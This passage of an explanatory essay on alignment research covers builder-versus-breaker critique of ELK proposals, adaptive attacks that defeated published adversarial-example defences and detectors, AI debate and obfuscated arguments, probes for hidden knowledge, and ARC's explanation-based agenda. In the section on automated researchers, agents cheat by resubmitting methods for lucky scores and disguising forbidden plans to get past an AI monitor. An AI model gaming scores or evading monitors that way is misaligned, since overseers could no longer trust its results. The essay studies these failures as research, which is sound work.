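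One participant then supplied roughly the kind of case Christiano had asked for. In it, a language model with frozen parameters is connected to a simple system that gives it goals and somewhere to store text. The model writes down ideas, tests them, records what worked, and gradually learns to write better prompts for itself, perhaps in a code that only it can read. The whole system could become much more capable without any further gradient descent, while the reporter, whose parameters are also frozen, fails to keep up. The participant didn't claim that this was likely. But it gives a builder a specific problem to work on, because in ARC's usual picture the reporter is kept up to date as gradient descent changes the predictor, and here gradient descent has stopped.

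### How to make an objection useful

A criticism is more useful when it names the step that fails, because "this plan misses the hard part" doesn't tell the author what to address. For example, Yudkowsky's worry about workers who don't understand the whole applies to the group that answers questions in Christiano's capability amplification, and his worry about imitation applies to the training that follows. Christiano could answer either worry without addressing the other, and readers can tell which one he has answered.

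A critic can name an instance that the plan would have to handle. It doesn't have to be realistic (Hessian-free optimisation was already out of date when Yudkowsky chose it), but it has to be specific enough for both sides to agree on whether the plan handles it. A critic can do this even when the worry is about ways of thinking that no human understands. Christiano suggests taking a fact about reasoning that people discovered partly by luck and asking whether the method would have worked if they had never discovered it.

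It helps when critics say what change would satisfy them. Yudkowsky's conditions and Christiano's statement about what would defeat his position were useful partly because they overlapped. Both thought a great deal depended on whether developers could trust the AI that does the imitating, so further work on that question could change either man's mind.

An objection that does none of this may still be correct. Wentworth is right that researchers would be foolish to ignore a recurring hunch, and they can reasonably let it affect which plans they work on. But the objection doesn't rule a plan out, and anyone counting refuted methods shouldn't include that plan until somebody finds a case that confirms the objection.

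## Attacking methods that already run

A breaker has less to argue about when a method exists as working code and its inventors have published a performance figure, because anyone can run the code and try to prove the figure wrong. Researchers have done this many times with image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck".

A classifier that gets 95% of ordinary photographs right can get nearly all of them wrong after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. They have published many defences that they said would stop them, and three studies between 2017 and 2020 tested 32 of these defences by attacking them.

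### How an attack searches

A claim about a defence must state how much the attacker may change the picture. A common limit is 0.031 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256. The defence's robust accuracy is its worst-case accuracy within that limit, meaning the share of test pictures it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does.

Attackers usually search with gradients, the same tool that developers use for training. Training adjusts the network to lower its error on a picture, whereas an attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to raise the error:

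1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point close to it.
2. Calculate which direction of change in each pixel would raise the network's error.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit, and return to step 2.

In symbols, each round computes

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + *α* × sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

where *L* is the error, *y* is the correct label, *α* is the size of the step and Proj pulls the picture back inside the limit.

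In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. The attacker usually rewrites *L* so that a high score means the picture has got past that defence. Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search in a similar way, by choosing irrelevant words that the method was likely to pick up.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust, because a better attack might have worked. A defence's true robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under any particular attack, so a poor test can only overestimate its robustness.

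### Ten detectors

Early attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who didn't know the detector existed, those who knew how its developers had trained it, and those who knew everything about it.

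Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against attackers who didn't know about them. One, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the simple attacks its inventors had used. Against a stronger general-purpose attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Attackers who knew exactly how the detectors worked defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

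One of the failures resembles that of the cow detector that relied on grass. A detector had found a statistical difference between real handwritten digits and altered ones, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the edges of the images. The digits in that dataset are centred, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks happened to change them. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

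The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. Their measure of success varied too wildly for the search to follow, so they searched instead for a picture that could fool many of the randomly reduced networks at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a working defence. The detector did force them to make changes about five times larger on colour photographs, although people still couldn't see them, and they thought it was the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken.

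### Defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers from one machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed, without a mathematical proof, that its defence could withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which stop the attacker's search from working but leave the adversarial examples in place.

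Defences can make gradients hard for an attacker to use in several ways. Some include a step that has no useful gradient. Others behave randomly, so a direction that helps the attacker on one run may not help on the next. Others pass the picture through such a long calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Thermometer encoding is an example of a step with no slope. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.67 gives the same row, and the next change comes just above 0.7. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to improve an attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. The inventors had measured 50% accuracy for the encoding on its own, and the new attack reduced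 it to 0%.

In the original paper, the inventors also tested a version trained on adversarial examples. It scored 80% against attackers who could see inside the network but only 67% against pictures made by attacking a different network. Extra information can't make a competent attacker do worse, so these results already showed that the attack using it was flawed.

Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its inventors had considered an attack that accounted for more of the randomness, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random variations, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

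### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues' *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), almost no researchers tested new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third of new defences faced them in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and defeated all of them with well-known attack techniques.

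The table gives six examples, all tested on small colour photographs. Attackers could change each colour value by up to about 0.031, except in the test of ensemble diversity, where the limit was 0.01.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50% | 0.16% | The attack followed gradients that the defence had scrambled |
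| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | An unstable calculation spoiled the gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped after 10 steps |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 44% | The attack averaged several failed attempts instead of averaging the gradient at each step |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | The attack didn't average over the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | The attack tried to fool every detector when fooling one was enough |

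An attack's success can depend heavily on persistence. Ensemble diversity is a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers. Making the attack's steps three times as large reduced the defense's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Starting three times from different random points reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of search, repeated a few times, reduced it to zero.

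Tramèr and colleagues thought the inventors of asymmetrical adversarial training had done everything right, and at first expected the method to resist attack. It uses one detector for each category, and only the detector for the category that the classifier picks can reject a picture. The inventors' attack was allowed only a small change to the picture, and wasted part of it on the other detectors. Targeting one category at a time, and trying each in turn, worked much better.

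These results bear on the suggestion in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that developers could use many imperfect reporters at once, hoping that at least one would notice each problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested the equivalent idea for images and found that combined defences were not much stronger than the individual ones, because an attacker can search for one image that gets past all of them. The same could happen in the SmartVault if the AI searched for plans that every reporter approved. The comparison would be weaker if the search ignored the reporters' answers.

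Tramèr and colleagues add that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving last year's attacks is therefore little evidence that a defence works. They also doubt that any automated tool can replace an attacker who thinks about the particular defence. The best tool available at the time had already been used on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while the team's own attacks succeeded completely.

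### What held up

The most durable result of these studies was adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 without being able to refute its inventors' claims. Developers attack the network while they train it, and train it to classify the altered pictures correctly. If *θ* stands for the network's adjustable strengths and *δ* for a change within the limit *ε*, they look for the *θ* that achieves

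min over *θ* of the average over pictures of (max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*))

The inner part is the breaker's move and the outer part is the builder's. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with the step-by-step search.

Under attack at the usual limit of 0.031, the network classified only 47% of the pictures correctly. Adversarial training survived because its inventors had claimed a modest figure and tested it properly. Athalye and colleagues also noted that the method was hard to use on large collections of photographs, and that training against one kind of small change gave only limited protection against others.

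Adversarial training is also only as good as the attack that developers train with. The versions of k-Winners Take All and ME-Net in the table both included adversarial training but were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ME-Net's training attack had been too weak to find the worst changes.

Certified defences avoid this uncertainty because they come with a proof that no attack within the limit can work. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 6 points above every other category, and its developers can prove that this lead shrinks by at most 200 points for each unit of change in the picture. Then no change smaller than 6/200 = 0.03 can alter the answer. The study by Athalye and colleagues covered only defences without proofs, so it left out two papers with provable claims.

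Attacks and certificates limit the true figure from opposite sides:

share of pictures with a proof ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ share that survives the best known attack

If developers can prove that no attack of a given kind changes the model's answer on 40% of pictures, and the best known attack of that kind fails on 60%, then the true share of pictures that resist every such attack is between 40% and 60%. Better attacks can lower the upper limit, and better proofs can raise the lower one.

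A certificate covers only the kind of change stated in its theorem. A proof about small changes to pixels doesn't apply to a picture that has been rotated or partly covered with a sticker. Alignment methods are harder to certify because there is no obvious limit to put in the theorem. Nobody has a measure of distance that separates the plans a reporter must handle from the ones it can ignore.

### Automated researchers as builders

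Researchers can also use tests like these to guide repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), unsupported claims, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

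For each kind, five agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent:

1. read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted
2. proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results
3. submitted its code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model
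4. trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five public tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would average 53% but have a geometric mean of 0, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

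According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the leading methods also beat the original models on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly also appeared in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single test, the results did not generalise.

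### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference to their results.

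The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers.

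Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The comparison is more informative about cost. An agent's computing cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150, so agents can try far more ideas for the same money.

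In another experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But these agents were trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

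Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their results, but warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

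The repairs have passed a reasonable first test by the standard of the image studies, but they haven't yet faced the hardest one, in which an adaptive attacker studies the finished repair and then designs the test. Chen and colleagues chose their tests before the agents designed the repairs. This matters most for disguised harmful requests, because a real opponent would study the repair before attacking it. It matters less for unsupported claims, because users who ask ordinary questions aren't searching for a weakness.

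The results also don't extend to problems like eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure, and contrast them with ELK, where it is hard to tell whether a method has worked. They add that some failures may be too new or rare for anyone to have written a test, so agents would have nothing to improve.

### Checking a test and a defeat

These studies suggest what to look for when somebody says that a defence works:

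- The claim states what the attacker may change and what they know, precisely enough for someone else to test it.
- Somebody attacked the finished defence using full knowledge of how it works, and kept going until extra steps and fresh starts stopped helping.
- An attacker with no limit on changes succeeds every time. If not, the attack itself is faulty, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture.
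- Attacks don't get worse when they use more information or take more steps.
- The results for a detector include how many harmless inputs it rejects.
- The defence beats simpler ones, such as adversarial training alone, on more than one set of data.

A claim to have defeated a defence needs checking too:

- The attack stays within the limits that the inventors stated.
- The attackers used the inventors' own code, or rebuilt the defence faithfully. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the code wasn't available.
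- The inventors had a chance to check the result. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen groups, and the twelve that replied confirmed the attacks.
- The conclusion covers only what failed. Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless, and some might work in another form.

Nobody can dismiss a failure shown in an experiment as far-fetched, but it applies only to the system that failed. The failure in ARC's human simulator counterexample is less certain to occur, but could affect any method that relies only on questions people can answer, including methods for future models.

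Experimental attackers also need to know when they have succeeded. This is easy with pictures, because anyone can see the mistake when a classifier labels an altered photograph of a cat as a truck. With the SmartVault, researchers can study cases where they know the truth and hide it from the viewer, but they can't collect examples of deceptions that no person understands.

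## Choosing what to do after a counterexample

When a breaker finds a counterexample, the builder can abandon the method. The alternatives are to reject the counterexample, restrict what they claim for the method, repair the method, or change the problem. Each of these alternatives can be sensible, but can also be a way of avoiding bad news.

### Lakatos and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined these choices in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a book about mathematics that he wrote as a classroom discussion. The class is studying polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the class believes that

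*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

For a cube, vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. Then a student describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. The total for both surfaces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

| Response | What a student might say about the hollow cube | When the response is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
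| Reject the counterexample ("monster-barring") | That isn't a real polyhedron | The definition already excluded the case, or the case is impossible |
| Restrict the claim ("exception-barring") | The formula holds for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes | People can tell in advance which cases are covered, and the covered cases are still worth having |
| Repair ("lemma-incorporation") | The surface is in two separate pieces, so nobody can stretch it flat. The theorem should require a surface that can be stretched flat | The change deals with the step that failed, and breakers then attack the new version |
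| Change the problem | What does *V* − *E* + *F* depend on, if it isn't always 2? | An answer to the new question would help with the old one |

Restricting the formula to convex solids is safe, but it excludes many dented solids that also satisfy it. Going back to the proof shows why the hollow cube fails, which gives a better idea of where the formula holds.

Christiano was justified in rejecting his own story about an AI that simulates atoms, because he found a contradiction in it. ARC was also justified in excluding the "banana" reporter, because it did so when it set the rules. A builder who accepts the rules and then calls each new bad reporter unrealistic is monster-barring. Restricting a method to small models is reasonable only if developers can tell when a model has become too big, and they can rarely work out that size from a counterexample on paper.

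### Debate and arguments nobody can check

Debate has gone through the longest series of repairs. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people. Two AIs argue for different answers, a human picks the winner, and developers train both AIs to win.

Suppose one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result. The author defends the function by tracing its steps, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A human can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

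Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. The dishonest debaters found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later. A new rule let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had gone.

The researchers had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the argument contains a mistake but neither can find it. To construct one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably relies on several false claims, but the debater doesn't know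 which ones.

Prime numbers give a simple illustration. Suppose *x* is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that *x* isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that *x* is prime can:

1. divide the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges, and claim that none of them contains a factor
2. let the opponent choose a range to dispute
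3. divide that range into ten smaller ones, and continue in the same way.

Exactly one range contains a factor, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring *x*, and a lot of encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. An opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly at each level, so the chance of catching the lie after 20 levels is 1 in 10²⁰.

The judge can hardly tell which debater is lying, because every step they check in an honest argument is right and so is nearly every step they check in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the prime number example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof behind the quick test is much easier than finding a factor. But they saw no such difference in the physics arguments. The judges couldn't simply distrust long arguments either,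 because two honest ones had around 30 steps each when less than half written.

Barnes and Christiano responded by restricting their claim to say that people can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough for someone to find any mistake, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these, so the restriction excludes many of the uses they had wanted debate for.

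### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, repaired the method by removing the hidden parts of the argument. In the simplest version:

1. One AI writes out every step of its reasoning.
2. The other AI points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. A human checks only that step, and the result decides the debate.

An obfuscated argument works because most of it is never written out. In this setup, an honest AI can redo every step of its opponent's argument, so it can always find the mistake, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

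People often disagree, so a more complicated version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other AI objects, human raters look at the study. The first AI wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

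An AI could still cheat by shifting every estimate slightly. If it moves 1,000 estimates by 0.001 each, none of the changes will be noticeable, but together they could reverse the answer. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument isn't too sensitive:

change in the probability of the final answer < *K* × largest change in any single judgement

The number of human judgements then grows with *K*². For a million-step argument, this greatly reduces the judgements needed if *K* stays small, but not if *K* is 1,000 or more. Even when *K* is 1, a disputed step would need around 20 million human judgements with the constants in the published protocol. Practical versions would presumably use far fewer, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that they worked.

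The main drawback of the repair is that the AI has to write an argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later discussion of the problem, points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The theorem also assumes that the AIs can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are trustworthy.

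### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and Irving tried again with other colleagues. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the AIs can once again explore a small part of a long argument. The prover, Alice, makes the argument. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely the claim is to be true.
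2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice earns points if she correctly says whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low compared with these new ones.
5. Alice picks a subclaim to dispute, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

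Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The important change from ordinary debate is that Alice has to find the error in Bob's estimates, rather than Bob having to find the error in her argument.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then certain that her conclusion is wrong, while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

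0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever Alice does, some Bob exists who can keep her from profiting much by lying, using effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also earn a reward, but only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. In a stable argument, small changes in how likely the subclaims are can't make a large difference to the conclusion. They measure this with a number *ρ*:

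chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × largest chance that any one subclaim changes

Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change that conclusion, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof with 100 steps, one mistake is enough to invalidate the proof, so *ρ* is 100.

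Alice can therefore lose with a correct argument if she knows only unstable ways to make it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. For mathematics, they suggest that the AIs could write proofs for a computer to check and use debate for the rest.

Several gaps remain between the theorem and a working method:

- The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. It shows that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find one.
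- The limit on Bob's effort includes the factor *q* × 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten.
- The guarantee is about averages. A breaker who uses ARC's worst-case standard could still describe rare questions that the AI answers wrongly.
- Human judges may make systematic errors, and Alice might hide information in how she words her subclaims.

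The first version of the main theorem was also wrong because of its definition of stability. Three of the authors found the error and corrected the definition, so the theorem went through one round of the process Lakatos describes.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) changes the design again, using one AI instead of two. The 2023 team used competing AIs because famous theorems about checking a single prover no longer hold when the computation depends on human judgements that nobody can write as code. *How to Avoid Debate* extends single-prover methods to some computations of this kind.

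### Testing whether models hide what they know

Before repairing a method, a builder might want to know whether the counterexample happens in practice. To test this for the human simulator, researchers need a model whose answers contradict the information it has learned, in a case where they can check the truth.

Mallen, Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made models like this by training them to answer wrongly in marked contexts and correctly elsewhere. They then looked for the right answer inside the model with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong.

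Later experiments vary the design:

- Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.
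- *Split Personality Training* trains a second personality inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of training a separate program to read it.
- *MechELK* (2026) uses three open models and several tests, including 1,200 factual questions with quirky models. It also counts false alarms, in which a method reports hidden knowledge that isn't there. This matters because a method that always claimed to find a hidden truth would look good on quirky models alone.

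These experiments show that training a model to say something false doesn't necessarily remove the truth from its internal activity or make it hard to find. If the probes had failed on facts that people already know, ELK would look very difficult.

Their success is much weaker evidence against ARC's counterexample. The researchers trained the quirky models on false answers, whereas ARC's human simulator could arise from perfectly accurate labels. People also have words for the hidden facts in these experiments, such as the answer to a question or a secret word, so the experiments don't test the mismatch between human and model concepts that worries ARC most.

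Researchers could more directly test ARC's assumption that translating what a model knows is harder than simulating a human. They could train larger models on the same facts and measure how complicated a probe has to be to extract them. If simple probes kept working, the assumption would look less plausible, at least for facts that people can check.

### ARC changes the problem

ARC responded to its own counterexamples by switching from training a reporter to looking for explanations of why the predictor makes its forecasts. It wanted explanations that a computer could use even if no human understood them.

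ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes how this could help with ELK:

1. Develop a formal language for heuristic arguments, which are reasons to expect something that fall short of proof.
2. Find such an argument for why the predictor usually forecasts that the camera will show a diamond.
3. For each new plan, check whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason.

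If the camera usually shows the diamond because the diamond stays where it is, a forecast that relies on a hacked camera should have a different explanation. Developers could reject the plan because of that difference, without asking "Is the diamond there?" ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It doesn't need a translator, which is where many earlier proposals failed.

Mathematicians often use heuristic arguments. Around one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If the primality of a number were independent of the primality of the number two above it, about 1 in 190 numbers would begin a pair of primes two apart. Reasoning like this suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it. But a further argument can revise the estimate. Primes above 2 are odd, and if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, so their chances of being prime aren't independent.

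ARC conjectures that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation of this kind, and that in the right language the explanation isn't much longer than the fact. A neural network is a mathematical object, so its behaviour should have explanations too.

### Objections from a former member

David Matolcsi worked on this at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argued that ARC didn't know what its explanations should leave out.

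Some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because those words appeared together in its training data, and an explanation should treat that as given. But if an explanation can also treat "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as given, we will miss a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

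An explanation can also go beyond what the model knows. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it got to deception. ARC needed a way to direct the search towards what mattered, and Matolcsi thought it had no good plan for this.

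He also worried about explanations that refer to goals. You expect to find food in a shop, without knowing the details of how it got there, because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or hacks the camera.

He reported that people at ARC usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but his own estimate was much lower. He still thought the work might produce useful techniques.

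### Competing with sampling

During 2025, ARC chose a more specific goal. Developers would like to know how often a model will do something catastrophic, but they learn almost nothing about very rare events by trying many inputs and counting the catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Counting catastrophes would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 1 in 10¹⁸.

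ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that this kind of reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network, there should be an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that makes it possible to produce an estimate as accurate as sampling would with the same amount of computation. The estimate has to be mechanistic, meaning it can't assume that untested inputs will behave like tested ones.

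Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, so there are about a million combinations, and a rough analysis suggests its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 combinations and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it had an explanation for the pattern. ARC wants this caution because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that developers try.

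ARC's first statement of the principle had an obvious counterexample, because the "explanation" could just contain the answer. ARC fixed the statement by requiring one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

The main result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output without running it. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes that distribution. In a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs, with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

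The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't tried to make it fast on real hardware. The paper behind the result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also leaves open whether the approach can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones at high precision. Most importantly, the algorithm relies on the network being random, so it would miss the patterns that training creates. ARC hopes to record these patterns as they form.

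The new goal also changed ARC's answer to Matolcsi. In a 2026 reply to his post, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that it would still accept unexplained facts about the outside data, but no longer about a network's own calculations. In 2025, ARC might have treated the value of a queen in chess as an unexplained fact. Now it wants to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than it could by playing the games. The explanation would also describe the whole model, so ARC would no longer have to decide which of the model's behaviours were worth explaining.

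This answer makes ARC's claim more ambitious and easier to refute, the opposite of monster-barring. But ARC still has to separate what a model learned about the world from how it calculates. Another ARC researcher at first hoped to set this problem aside, but later agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic application to alignment would have to deal with it.

The connection with ELK has weakened. In 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection was mostly on hold, and that nobody had managed to state it as a precise conjecture. He added that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. If ARC can estimate rare catastrophes but can't tell when a good result has a bad cause, it will still need a reliable way to recognise a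 catastrophe, which the SmartVault's cameras can't provide.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the work as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the program, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail.

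## Comparing with cryptography, where broken schemes led to trusted ones

Cryptographers have also spent decades proposing schemes and breaking each other's, and people now trust the resulting encryption to protect bank transfers and private messages. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan says that people with the best tools should keep trying to break encryption, because nothing else would make us trust it more.

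Many broken encryption schemes led nowhere, so the long list of failed alignment methods is not encouraging in itself. It matters why some of the breaks in cryptography were useful.

### Knapsack encryption

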